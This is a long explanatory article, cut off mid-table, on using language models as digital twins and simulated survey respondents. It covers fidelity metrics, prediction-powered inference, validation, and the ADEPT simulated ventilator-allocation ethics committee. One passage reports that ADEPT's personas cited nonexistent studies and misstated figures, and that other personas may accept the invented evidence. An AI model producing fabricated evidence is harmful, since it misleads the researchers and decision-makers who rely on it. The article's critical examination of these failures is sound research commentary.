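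A correlation can mislead in the same way if a researcher calculates it across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. Some statements get stronger agreement than others from almost everyone, so a twin can reproduce this shared pattern without capturing anything specific to its original. In the rerun of the interview study, the correlation between the interview twins' Big Five scores and the real ones was 0.83 across each person's five traits, but 0.56 across people. Even the demographic twins reached 0.73 across traits, although their average error was no smaller than that from guessing the sample average for everyone.

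The problem also arises for twins built from people's writing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer personality scores from such text and found that many predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default profile of a typical person. GPT-4 did better for some traits, but the paper treats this as a limited exception and concludes that a low average error is not evidence that a model can predict individuals' scores.

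### Taking an answer apart

Ahn and colleagues separate the part of an answer that a question draws from everyone from the part that belongs to the individual. They do this in three steps:

answer = item mean + deviation

deviation = stable signal + noise

stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal

Suppose the average rating of a planned bus lane is 60 and one resident gives it 85. Her deviation is +25. If she answered many times, her ratings would average 80, so 20 points of the deviation are stable signal and the other 5 are noise, perhaps from a bad morning in traffic. She tends to rate everything about 4 points higher than other people do, which is her person signal. The remaining 16 points are her person-by-item signal, or what she in particular thinks about this bus lane:

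85 = 60 + 4 + 16 + 5

The researchers measure how well twins predict deviations using de-meaned R². They subtract the human item mean from each real answer and each prediction, pool all the pairs of people and questions, and square the correlation between the two sets of deviations. Exact predictions score 100%, and predictions unrelated to the people score about 0%. Guessing 70 for everyone in the earlier example earns no credit, because all the predicted deviations are zero. The twin that was 10 points too high each time would score 100% on that one question, because its deviations rise and fall exactly with the real ones. De-meaned R² therefore measures how well predictions distinguish between people, and a researcher who needs accurate values should also report an error measure.

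The table gives results for four datasets. SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments. The predictions for it come from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on human answers to 170 of those experiments. The ANES row uses four attitude questions that GPT-3 answered in the study by Argyle and colleagues.

| Dataset | De-meaned R² | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item-mean baseline |
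|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| ANES | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210, 40 unseen studies | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The baseline beat the twins every time. It has an advantage, because it uses human answers to the same question, which twins are supposed to make unnecessary. A researcher without those answers cannot use it. But the comparison is meant to test whether the twins use what is special about each person, and a method that did so well enough should be able to beat a guess that ignores the person. A small survey is also enough to gain this advantage. Peng and colleagues estimate that the megastudy's twins predicted the average answer to a question about as well as a survey of ten people would.

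Low scores might also mean that people are unpredictable. A single answer per person cannot settle this, but the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 can. If S is the variance of the stable signal and N the variance of the noise, and the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, then the correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions is

S / (S + N)

This came to 0.612, which is also the highest de-meaned R² that any predictor could achieve, because even perfect knowledge of the stable signal would not predict the noise. The twins' 5.3% is about 9% of this maximum, so most of the variance they missed was predictable in principle.

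Nearly all of the stable signal was specific to the question, with the person-by-item signal making up 54.8 of the 61.2 points and the person signal 6.4. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins never received, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. A long record can show that someone is anxious, frugal and generally agreeable but contain nothing about their views on a specific issue, such as bus lanes.

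### Longer records, other models and fine-tuning

A longer record helps twins a little, as expected if they lack information. In the megastudy, de-meaned R² rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. Changing the model did not raise it further; GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini all scored between 2.2% and 3.4%.

The records contain more useful information than the twins' predictions reflected. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method for combining many weak clues, to the same records. It scored 9.0% in the megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the twins' scores. The comparison was not equal, because the regression had been trained on other participants' answers to each target question. But the result shows that part of the problem is working out which old answers are relevant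 to a new question.

Researchers have tried to help the model by reorganising the record, with mixed results. Replacing the interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while summarising the Twin-2K-500 records lowered it by almost four. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) takes this as a sign that a record's organisation matters as well as its length, and proposes sorting the record into a person's background, way of making decisions and preferences. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) instead selects the survey answers that should count in each prediction. Its evidence covers new people and new products, but only within a task about prices.

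Fine-tuning made the twins' answers vary almost as much as real people's, but made the twins worse at capturing how particular people differed on particular items. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. However, its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 points of the variance in deviations to 1.7, and its item means moved further from the human ones.

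Fine-tuning works much better on questions that were in the training data. One version of the SocSci210 model scored 7.6% on the studies used in its training and 0.7% on the others. In the interview study, a smaller model fine-tuned on participants' data matched 75.2% of the GSS answers, more than any of the prompted twins, but it too had trained on other people's answers to those questions. Fine-tuning could therefore help fill gaps in an existing survey, but it offers little help with new questions.

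### What the twins get right

The twins' answers contain a weak but real signal about the particular person whose record the model received. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the megastudy's predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, de-meaned R² fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%.

Digital twins also track individual people's answers much better on some questions than on others. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for particular policies, the twins recovered 13.4 points of the variance in deviations, about a quarter of the available person-by-item signal. On 29 questions from other tasks, they recovered 0.4 points, even though people's answers were almost as stable. A record that includes party and ideology is more useful for predicting support for deportations than for predicting answers to a puzzle about two trays of marbles. However, Peng and colleagues found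 lower correlations for the political outcomes in the megastudy, so twins don't always do better on political questions.

The rerun of the interview study provides the best evidence for twins so far. Twins given both interview and survey answers matched their originals on 73% of GSS answers and a persona-free version of the model on 64%, the reverse of the first distortion in the megastudy. Their average error on the Big Five was 0.47 on a five-point scale, clearly lower than the 0.65 from guessing the sample average. The interview twins' correlation of 0.56 across people means that about 69% of those predicted to be in the upper half would actually be there, compared with 56% in the megastudy. But in the economic games, the same twins' correlation across people was only 0.11.

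The two projects used different models and different questions, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. The weak results in the games suggest that a newer model is not enough. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with Twin-2K-500 and suspected that the twins did poorly because the records had little to do with the tasks. They therefore added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, where party membership matters directly. In both tests, the twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which people differed from the average, so even an obviously relevant fact is not always enough. Newer models and richer records improved some aspects of the twins' performance but did not reliably reduce the amount of human data a study needed.

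### Which research questions need individual fidelity

Accurate predictions for each person matter when a study draws conclusions about particular people, such as how one member of a long-running survey would have answered skipped questions, or which people would apply for a job or share a false story. Sometimes it is enough to rank people correctly. A researcher choosing whom to invite for a follow-up interview may only need to identify the likely opponents of a plan, which is possible even if every prediction is 10 points too high.

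Depending on its question, an experiment may need predictions of the average effect or of how individuals differ from it. Twins might correctly predict that a message raises support for vaccination by five points on average without predicting whom it persuades and whom it puts off. Wang and colleagues show that predicting individual differences also matters when researchers hope to use twins to survey fewer people, a use discussed in the next section.

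The demands on a twin are highest when it acts on someone's behalf, such as by negotiating for them or representing them in a discussion. When a decision matters to a known person, the evidence favours asking them. Even a month-old answer gave researchers nearly six times as much information about someone's particular view of a question as a twin built from hundreds of answers to other questions.

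## Combining simulated answers with human ones

Even a weak simulation can save a researcher some interviews if real people also answer the same question. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) call this a mixed subjects design. Researchers interview a sample of people, have a language model predict the answers of both that sample and a much larger group they did not interview, and combine the results with a formula. Broska told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that human responses are "very informative but expensive" and predictions are "not so informative but cheap".

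The formula comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few careful measurements with many predictions of uncertain quality, which can come from any kind of model. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that, for averages, the method uses the same logic as the "difference estimator", which survey statisticians used long before language models existed.

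### How the correction works

Suppose a city wants to know how its residents would rate a congestion charge from 0 to 100. It interviews 500 residents chosen at random and has basic facts about 5,000 others, also chosen at random. A researcher writes a persona for each of the 5,500, and a model predicts each resident's rating.

| | 500 interviewed | 5,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| Average real rating | 52 | unknown |
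| Average predicted rating | 63 | 65 |

The combined estimate is

estimate = human mean + λ × (mean prediction for the others − mean prediction for the interviewed)

where λ is a weight that reflects how useful the predictions are. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 52 + 0.5 × (65 − 63) = 53. The predictions for the interviewed residents are 11 points too high on average, but the formula uses only the 2-point difference between the groups. That difference suggests that the city happened to interview slightly too many opponents. If the model had rated everyone another 20 points higher, the averages would be 83 and 85, and the estimate would still be 53.

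The same cancellation happens when the model's errors vary from person to person. Because chance alone decided who was interviewed, the expected average prediction is the same in both groups, however bad the predictions are. Writing Y for a real answer and f for a prediction, the expected value of the estimate is

E[Y] + λ × (E[f] − E[f]) = E[Y]

This argument holds only if the others come from the same population as the people interviewed, so a researcher cannot invent 5,000 personas with whatever mix of ages and parties seems plausible. The model also must not have trained on the survey's own answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds that the result is exactly unbiased only if λ does not depend on the human answers. Researchers usually estimate λ from those answers, which matters little in a large sample but can matter in a small one. An unbiased estimate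 is correct on average over many possible samples, but Hullman and colleagues warn that no method guarantees a correct estimate from any single sample, and say that researchers often overlook this.

### What the simulated answers are worth

The human mean was already unbiased, so the reason to add predictions is precision. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate for n people interviewed and N others:

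variance = σ_Y²/n + λ²σ_f²(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/n

Here σ_Y² and σ_f² are the variances of the real and predicted answers, and Cov(Y, f) measures how far the two rise and fall together. The first term is the variance of an ordinary survey. The second is noise that the predictions add, and the third is noise that they remove. The weight with the lowest variance is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [σ_f²(1 + n/N)]

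Substituting it into the variance gives

variance = (σ_Y²/n) × (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and predicted answers across people. The effective sample size is the number of people who would give the same precision without any predictions. Since an ordinary survey of m people has a variance of σ_Y²/m,

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n))

For the city's survey, N/(N + n) is 5,000/5,500, or about 0.91.

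| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size with 5,000 simulated answers | With unlimited simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 519 | 521 |
| 0.5 | 647 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 902 | 980 |

At a correlation of 0.2, about the average for the digital twins in the megastudy, 5,000 simulated answers add as much precision as interviewing 19 more people. If an interview costs $10, that saves about $190, so the 5,500 predictions are worth roughly three and a half cents each. Generating more predictions barely helps, but improving them helps a great deal because the correlation is squared in the formula.

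The weight keeps poor predictions from making the estimate less precise. If the predicted ratings vary as much as the real ones and have a correlation of 0.2 with them, the best weight is 0.18. With a weight of 1, as in the original version of the method, the estimate would be only as precise as a survey of 294 people, and the city would have done better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023) introduced the adjustable weight for this reason. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary average of the human ratings.

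With these formulas, a simulation is useful to the extent that it captures differences between individuals, whereas most comparisons favor simulations with accurate averages. A model that gave every resident the correct average rating would contribute nothing, because its predictions for the two groups would always be identical. A model whose predictions were 20 points too high for everyone would still be valuable if it distinguished supporters from opponents. Twins that capture little about individual differences therefore do little to reduce the number of people a study needs, even when their averages are good.

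### Gains in real studies

Broska, Howes and van Loon used the design to estimate how different factors influenced people's choices in moral dilemmas. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones for an effective sample size of at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. For a simple average, that gain would need a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human answers. Hullman and colleagues also cite an application to two large social surveys, in which predictions increased the effective size of samples of 100 human responses by at most 14%. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka likewise treat predictions as extra measurements alongside the human data in randomised experiments.

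Wei and Zhu ran a broader test on 83 outcomes from two American surveys, the 2022 General Social Survey and the 2017 National Health Interview Survey. For the uninterviewed group, they used more than three million records from the American Community Survey, which covers facts such as age, education and income but not the opinions or most of the health outcomes they tested. They compared language models with conventional statistical models trained on human answers to the same questions.

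| Source of the predictions | Average gain, opinion survey | Average gain, health survey |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model trained on earlier years | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

In a survey the size of the 2022 General Social Survey (3,544 people), a 2.8% gain is equivalent to about 99 extra interviews. Gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients, which describe how an outcome differs between groups when other traits stay the same. Researchers who study disagreement between groups often need those coefficients more than the overall average.

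The conventional models had an advantage because they were trained on past answers, which don't exist for a new question. For self-rated health, one of the most predictable outcomes, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with real answers at 0.44 without training on the question. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and 0.46 after 1,000. Language models may therefore be most useful before researchers have collected enough answers to train a conventional model.

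Part of the problem is that people are hard to predict by any method, which also limits what better models can add. Researchers also need enough human answers to estimate the correction reliably, and Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected those answers would be just as happy using them alone. They often would be if the survey is already precise enough. Adding simulated answers makes more sense for an expensive study in which a few per cent more precision matters, such as a trial of a health intervention.

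### Trusting a simulation because it matched before

Hullman and colleagues use the term "heuristic validation" for checking a model against earlier human results and then trusting it on a new question. They contrast this with statistical calibration, which includes the mixed subjects design.

Miller describes a project in which Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 476 treatments from earlier randomised experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85, and the model predicted effects equally well in studies published after its training. This is good evidence that language models capture something about how people respond to persuasive messages. But Hullman and colleagues report that the simulated effects were larger on average than the human ones, an error that a correlation does not reveal.

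Hullman and colleagues draw on econometric work by Ludwig and others to set out what would justify treating a model's answers as human ones. The model must not have seen the relevant studies in training, which outsiders can rarely check because companies don't publish their training data. Its errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is analysing, which high accuracy does not guarantee. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but a regression using its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To confirm that the errors were harmless, a researcher would have to collect the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

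For confirmatory claims about people, Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend calibration with human data. They accept resemblance to human answers for exploratory work, such as improving a questionnaire or deciding which published findings to retest first. Even exploration has risks, because many effects in social science are small and simulations may get these wrong. In one set of experiments they describe, simulations got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller effects. Hullman's blog post *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) also suggests generating plausible data that contradict a researcher's expectations to test whether the planned analysis can handle them, which doesn't require accurate predictions.

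A more cautious method also uses a simulation's past accuracy to decide how much its answers should count. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models what percentage of a population would choose each answer, mostly without personas. It defines a simulation as "worth" r people if its average squared error over many questions equals that of a random sample of r people. A researcher who interviews n people can then count the simulation as r more respondents, and the combined estimate is on average as accurate as a survey of n + r people. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 people on 961 older survey questions and 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after its training.

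For a survey of 50 people, adding the equivalent of 49 more appears to help far more than prediction-powered inference, which would add about two at a correlation of 0.2, but it also brings the model's error on the new question into the result. If the simulation is 15 points too high, counting it as 49 people moves the estimate by about 7 points in a survey of 50 and by 1.3 points in a survey of 500. Such misses matter because they are concentrated in a few questions. On the older surveys, the worst tenth of questions produced half of the best model's squared error.

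Asking other models does not reveal these misses, because when the best model was more than five points off, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. All 16 models combined were worth only 25 people. Real answers helped much more. When Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the whole population's actual result and asked how particular groups had answered, its estimates were worth 163 members of each group, up from 27. Most of those polls concerned American politics, and the best model was worth only 13 to 17 people on three international collections, including surveys of Africa and Latin America.

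Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, address questions that have no human answers. They use a simulation's errors on past questions to widen the margin of error on the new one. Suppose a simulation was within 8 points of the human result on 18 of 19 earlier questions. If the new question is exchangeable with those, meaning there is no advance reason to expect a larger or smaller error on it, the simulation has at least a 90% chance (18 in 20) of being within 8 points again. A simulated result of 60% then becomes a range of 52% to 68%, before allowing for sampling error. This method makes the reasoning behind validation by resemblance explicit and shows how imprecise the result may be. A researcher still has to argue that the new question resembles the old ones, which is hardest for a new controversy or a group that earlier surveys neglected.

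### Matching the test to the use

In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) propose choosing how to test a simulation based on its intended use. Two of their three tests, predictive and distributional validity, correspond closely to individual and distributional fidelity. The third, substantive validity, requires an analysis that compares groups, or relates opinions to traits such as education, to give similar results on real and simulated data. It resembles the pattern correspondence of Argyle and colleagues. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues decline to combine the three tests into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide an important failure.

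One study tested four language models on a 2024 European survey of attitudes to AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to matching individual respondents' answers, but other models sometimes reproduced the spread of answers better. On broad attitudes, several models put age and education groups in roughly the right order even where they got the overall level wrong. A simulated sample could therefore be acceptable for finding out which age group is warier of AI but not for estimating how wary people are. Attitudes to specific uses of AI at work were particularly hard to reproduce.

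The framework clarifies what researchers should compare, but each comparison still needs human answers. A researcher whose simulation passes the right test on one survey must again assume that simulated answers will resemble human ones when using it for another. The mixed subjects design avoids this assumption by testing the predictions on the question under study. It requires only that the predictions reduce uncertainty about the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

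### What a correction cannot repair

Any fault in the human sample carries over into the correction. If opponents of the congestion charge refuse interviews more often than supporters with the same age, income and education, the human mean will overstate support, and so will the combined estimate. Wei and Zhu stress that the method does not by itself fix such gaps. The combined estimate can also be accurate overall but wrong for a small group. A correction based on 500 residents barely reflects the model's errors for the 12 who use wheelchairs, and 12 answers are too few to estimate a separate correction reliably.

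The method adjusts an average or another statistic, not the individual simulated answers, so a persona that misrepresents a disabled resident will still do so after the adjustment.

Simulated conversations are harder to correct. The correction depends on pairs of real and predicted answers to the same question, but in a debate each speaker responds to what others have just said. Once a persona makes a remark that its human counterpart would not have made, the discussions diverge and later remarks can no longer be paired. Researchers could instead hold human debates on the same topic and correct the average final vote, counting each debate as one observation. With 10 human groups, 1,000 simulated ones and a correlation of 0.2 between their votes, the effective sample size would be 10.4 groups. This would not correct the arguments in the simulated debates.

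## A simulated ethics committee on ventilator allocation

Zohny built ADEPT, the system behind the debating panels mentioned earlier, to simulate debates on medical dilemmas and keep a full record of them. The test case is a COVID-19 surge in which 58 patients need ventilators and only 32 are available. Two panels, each with six personas, voted on four rules for deciding who gets a ventilator.

| Rule | Who gets a ventilator | Can staff take it away for another patient? |
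|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamic prognosis | Those most likely to survive, with a new assessment every 48 hours | Yes |
| 2. Weighted lottery | Those most likely to survive; a lottery settles ties, with slightly better odds for health service staff and people from deprived areas | No |
| 3. One-shot allocation | Those most likely to survive, who keep it unless treatment becomes futile | No |
| 4. Essential-worker boost | As in rule 1, with extra points for essential workers | Yes |

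Four personas sat on both panels: a consequentialist, an intensive care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. The first panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, who starts from relationships and the needs of dependent people. In the second panel, a deontologist and a legal adviser replaced those two.

### From persona file to ballot

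Each persona is a plain text file that anyone can read and edit. It has fields for the persona's principle, core questions, decision criteria, forbidden moves and citations. The invented entries below show how such a file could define a consequentialist.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Principle | The right rule is the one with the best overall results for everyone affected. |
| Core questions | How many people survive under each rule? What happens to staff and to later patients? |
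| Decision criteria | Prefer the rule that saves the most years of healthy life, and count indirect effects. |
| Forbidden moves | Do not reject a rule only because it breaks a duty. |
| Citations | Books and articles by consequentialist philosophers. |

Small choices in a persona's file can affect how a debate ends. Because this persona is told to "count indirect effects", an opponent can persuade it by pointing to lawsuits or public anger. An instruction to count only survivors would make this consequentialist harder to persuade. Some philosophers defend each version of consequentialism.

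Both panels ran on o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. The personas gave opening statements, rebutted one another, and then voted for one rule by secret ballot. ADEPT saved every prompt, reply and vote.

### Three changed votes

| Rule | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamic prognosis | 2: nurse, consequentialist | 0 |
| 2. Weighted lottery | 4: disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | 4: disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal adviser |
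| 3. One-shot allocation | 0 | 2: virtue ethicist, deontologist |
| 4. Essential-worker boost | 0 | 0 |

The lottery won by four votes to two on both panels. According to Zohny's abstract, the new membership changed the final positions of four personas who stayed on the panel, but the tables show three changed votes. The nurse and the consequentialist moved from rule 1 to rule 2, and the virtue ethicist moved from rule 2 to rule 3. The disability-rights advocate chose rule 2 both times, perhaps for different reasons.

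New members can change a result just by voting differently from the members they replace. If the four continuing personas had repeated their first votes, the lottery would still have won the second vote, with three votes to two for dynamic prognosis and one for one-shot allocation. Zohny's more interesting claim is that the newcomers also changed how the continuing personas voted.

In *Press Replay on Ethics*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's summary for a general audience, Zohny traces the nurse's switch to the legal adviser, who argued that rules 1 and 4 could break British law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. On the first panel, the nurse and the consequentialist had both argued that dynamic prognosis would save more lives and that safeguards could make it humane. On the second, the consequentialist also considered the harm from lawsuits,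 lost public trust and moral injury (lasting distress from having acted against one's conscience). The virtue ethicist sided with the deontologist, who held that staff must not disconnect one patient for another's benefit.

A consequentialist who learns of further bad consequences should sometimes change sides. But Zohny also considers whether the shift was "adaptively convenient", and with good reason, because a consequentialist can count almost any objection as a bad consequence. The persona can therefore agree with whoever spoke last without abandoning its principle. Its change of mind would be more convincing if it had estimated how many more patients would die if the hospital gave up reallocation, and explained why the legal and psychological consequences outweigh those deaths.

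A human lawyer should also check the legal claim. If it is wrong, the nurse changed sides because of a mistake, and the consequentialist did so partly because of the same mistake.

### Could chance explain the changes?

Zohny ran each panel only once, at a reported temperature of 0.7. That setting may have had no effect, because Microsoft lists temperature among the settings that o3 does not support on its Azure service. The model's answers would still have varied between runs, so some votes might have changed if the same six personas had debated again.

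Suppose each continuing persona chooses one rule 80% of the time and a second rule 20% of the time, whoever else is on the panel. The chance that its votes differ between two runs is

1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32

If the four personas vary independently, the chance that at least three of them change is

4 × 0.32³ × 0.68 + 0.32⁴ ≈ 0.10

The result depends heavily on the first assumption.

| How often a persona makes its usual choice | Chance that one persona's vote differs between two runs | Chance that at least three of four differ |
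|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |
| 80% | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |

Measurements of other models do not settle which row applies. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations ten times each, and the most common answer came up in a median of 63% to 84% of trials. By the same calculation, personas that consistent would produce three or more changes by chance in 6% to 26% of comparisons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that repeated verdicts from the same model differed only 4% to 13% of the time. If that is the chance of a changed vote, three changes would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, and ventilator allocation is morally ambiguous.

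It is also doubtful that the personas change independently, because everyone on a panel responds to the same discussion. One chance remark about lawsuits could change several votes at once. In the extreme case where all four personas always changed together, the 80% example would produce three or more changes 32% of the time.

The direction of the changes is some evidence for Zohny's explanation. The nurse and the consequentialist gave up a rule that allows staff to reallocate ventilators, and the virtue ethicist moved to the rule that most firmly forbids it. Both newcomers had argued against reallocation. Unrelated random changes would be less likely to all go against reallocation, although one random shift early in the discussion could have the same effect.

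### How debates drift apart

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five language-model agents discuss 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds, usually with 20 runs per condition. Even at a temperature of 0, identical runs on a commercial service diverged.

The researchers then removed the remaining randomness by running a small open model on their own hardware, so that identical inputs produced identical debates. Rewording or reformatting the scenario without changing its meaning often changed the committee's decision. Agents that judged the scenario once, without discussion, were usually less sensitive to the wording, so the discussion seems to have magnified small differences.

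Giving the agents roles, as ADEPT does, can make the divergence worse. In one health scenario on the commercial service, the fitted growth rates imply that the distance between runs in the agents' stated preferences grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 without roles and about 2.5-fold with them. Letting agents see only the last three arguments, instead of the last 15, slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it. ADEPT's debates are much shorter than 20 rounds, so small differences have less time to grow.

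In a follow-up study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, two of the researchers (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) slightly altered a model's internal calculations at points where its two most likely tokens were nearly tied, which made it write something different. They followed 15 of these changes to the end of a committee's discussion, and three led to a different decision. This shows that a tiny change can reverse a decision, but the researchers selected the cases, so the result can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

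When a simulated panel is rerun with different members, its results may change because of the rerun itself. This happened in *CausalOdyssey* (2026), an unrelated medical system in which a team of AI agents ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed one agent at a time and reran the whole system on 624 patients. The removed agents worked after the ranking, so they could not have affected it. The share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first still changed by as much as 2.4 percentage points, because every rerun produced a new ranking. Anyone who did not know the order of the steps might have concluded that one of the agents was making the ranking worse.

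### What repeated runs would settle

Running the first panel several times would show how often each persona changes its vote when the membership stays the same. Repeating both panels would then allow a fair comparison. Suppose that in 50 runs of each, the nurse chose the lottery 20% of the time on the first panel and 70% on the second. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.09

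or about 9 percentage points. A gap of 50 points would be far too large to attribute to chance.

Zohny replaced two members at once, so it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the nurse responded to the legal adviser, the deontologist or the absence of the care ethicist. Two further panels, each with only one of the newcomers, would help separate these effects. A ballot before the rebuttals would show whether the nurse changed sides during the debate or favoured the lottery from the start.

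The agreement between the panels also needs testing, because the underlying model's preferences may explain why the lottery won. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 dilemmas, each with two medically defensible options. Every model favoured justice over benefiting the patient, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's choice. The models mostly interpreted justice as equal distribution rather than priority for those in greatest need, and they favoured justice most when a committee was deciding.

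The simulated committee's choice of a lottery fits that pattern, though not perfectly, because Zhao and colleagues did not test o3 and ADEPT's lottery only breaks ties between patients with the same prognosis. One could check this by asking o3 many times to choose a rule without any persona, and by running a panel of six identical neutral members. If these also choose the lottery, its two victories are weak evidence that people with different moral views could agree on it.

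To learn whether a real nurse would change sides after hearing from a lawyer, researchers would have to give the same case to human committees, again varying the members, because more simulated runs would not reveal this.

### Who decides what a persona represents?

Zohny raises this question and suggests peer review for personas. Reviewers could start with the files, but a model may not follow a theory even if the file describes it accurately. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three small open models to reason as a deontologist, a utilitarian (a kind of consequentialist) or a virtue ethicist. Each model answered three versions of a question about the same situation. The researchers translated the answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions between them.

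The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some contradictions may have been reasonable, since the versions emphasised slightly different moral tensions, and larger models might do better. But a persona that condemns a lie in one version and permits it in another has not represented its theory well in at least one of them. Reviewers would notice this only if they read its answers to many related questions.

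*Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a system for teaching ethics, used a more concrete standard for its personas. They included a philosophy student who reasons from duties and a social welfare student who represents care ethics. The research team agreed on three ideas that each persona should contribute at every stage of the discussion. This makes failures easy to spot, but it also means that each persona is judged against the team's own understanding of the view it represents.

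Reviewers of the nurse and disability-rights advocate personas should include several nurses and several disabled people, since no single one can speak for the rest. Even a careful review of every file would not reveal that an important persona is missing. Zohny gives the example of an Indigenous health advocate, without whom certain injustices might never come up.

### A laboratory with unreliable facts

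ADEPT's personas sometimes cited studies that do not exist. They also got numbers wrong when discussing quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long patients live with how well they live. Another persona in the debate may accept the invented evidence and change its vote. Zohny proposes connecting the personas to databases or web search. People would still have to check that each source supports the argument based on it.

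Zohny presents ADEPT as a "controlled laboratory for moral reasoning", not an oracle that gives correct answers. This is a fair description of what the system could become, since researchers can edit its files to change one thing at a time and others can inspect the saved transcripts. But two single runs are closer to a demonstration than an experiment, because they don't establish what the personas would usually say.

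One run can be enough to surface arguments. The second panel raised a legal objection, for example, which a real hospital committee could take to a lawyer regardless of how often the simulation produces it. But Zohny also wants the transcripts to show which arguments "tip the balance", and establishing that kind of cause and effect requires repeated runs.

### Virtual managers and Moral Foundations Theory

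Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, did repeat their simulation, and they compared it with human answers. They created personas of 181 current and former chief executives of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, who are difficult to recruit for experiments. The personas were based on Moral Foundations Theory, which describes what people treat as morally important instead of prescribing how they should reason. The theory has five foundations:

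| Foundation | Typical concern |
|---|---|
| Care/harm | Is someone suffering? |
| Fairness/cheating | Is someone being treated unjustly? |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Is someone betraying their group? |
| Authority/subversion | Is someone disrespecting legitimate authority? |
| Purity/degradation | Is someone doing something degrading or disgusting? |

Software analysed the executives' interviews, news coverage and annual reports, and scored each executive from 0 to 10 on each of the five foundations. In a trial with 25 executives, the researchers compared personas built from demographic facts, these scores, the original texts, or both scores and texts. Each persona completed a standard questionnaire about the foundations. The personas with scores but no texts did best. Their answers correlated with the scores at 0.60 to 0.67 for four foundations, but only 0.18 for authority.

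This mainly tests whether the model follows instructions. If the prompt says a persona cares a great deal about purity, the persona should say that purity matters. No executive completed the questionnaire, so the trial cannot show whether the scores were right. Adding the executives' own words also weakened the match, which is a bad sign.

The comparison with people was a harder test. In a 2015 study by Crone and Laham, 307 participants judged six dilemmas about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others. Those who cared more about harm or purity were less willing to accept the killing. The virtual executives judged the same dilemmas, using either one moral score at a time or all five together. The table shows how strongly concern for each foundation correlated with accepting the killing.

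| Foundation | People | Personas using one score | Personas using all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.21 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
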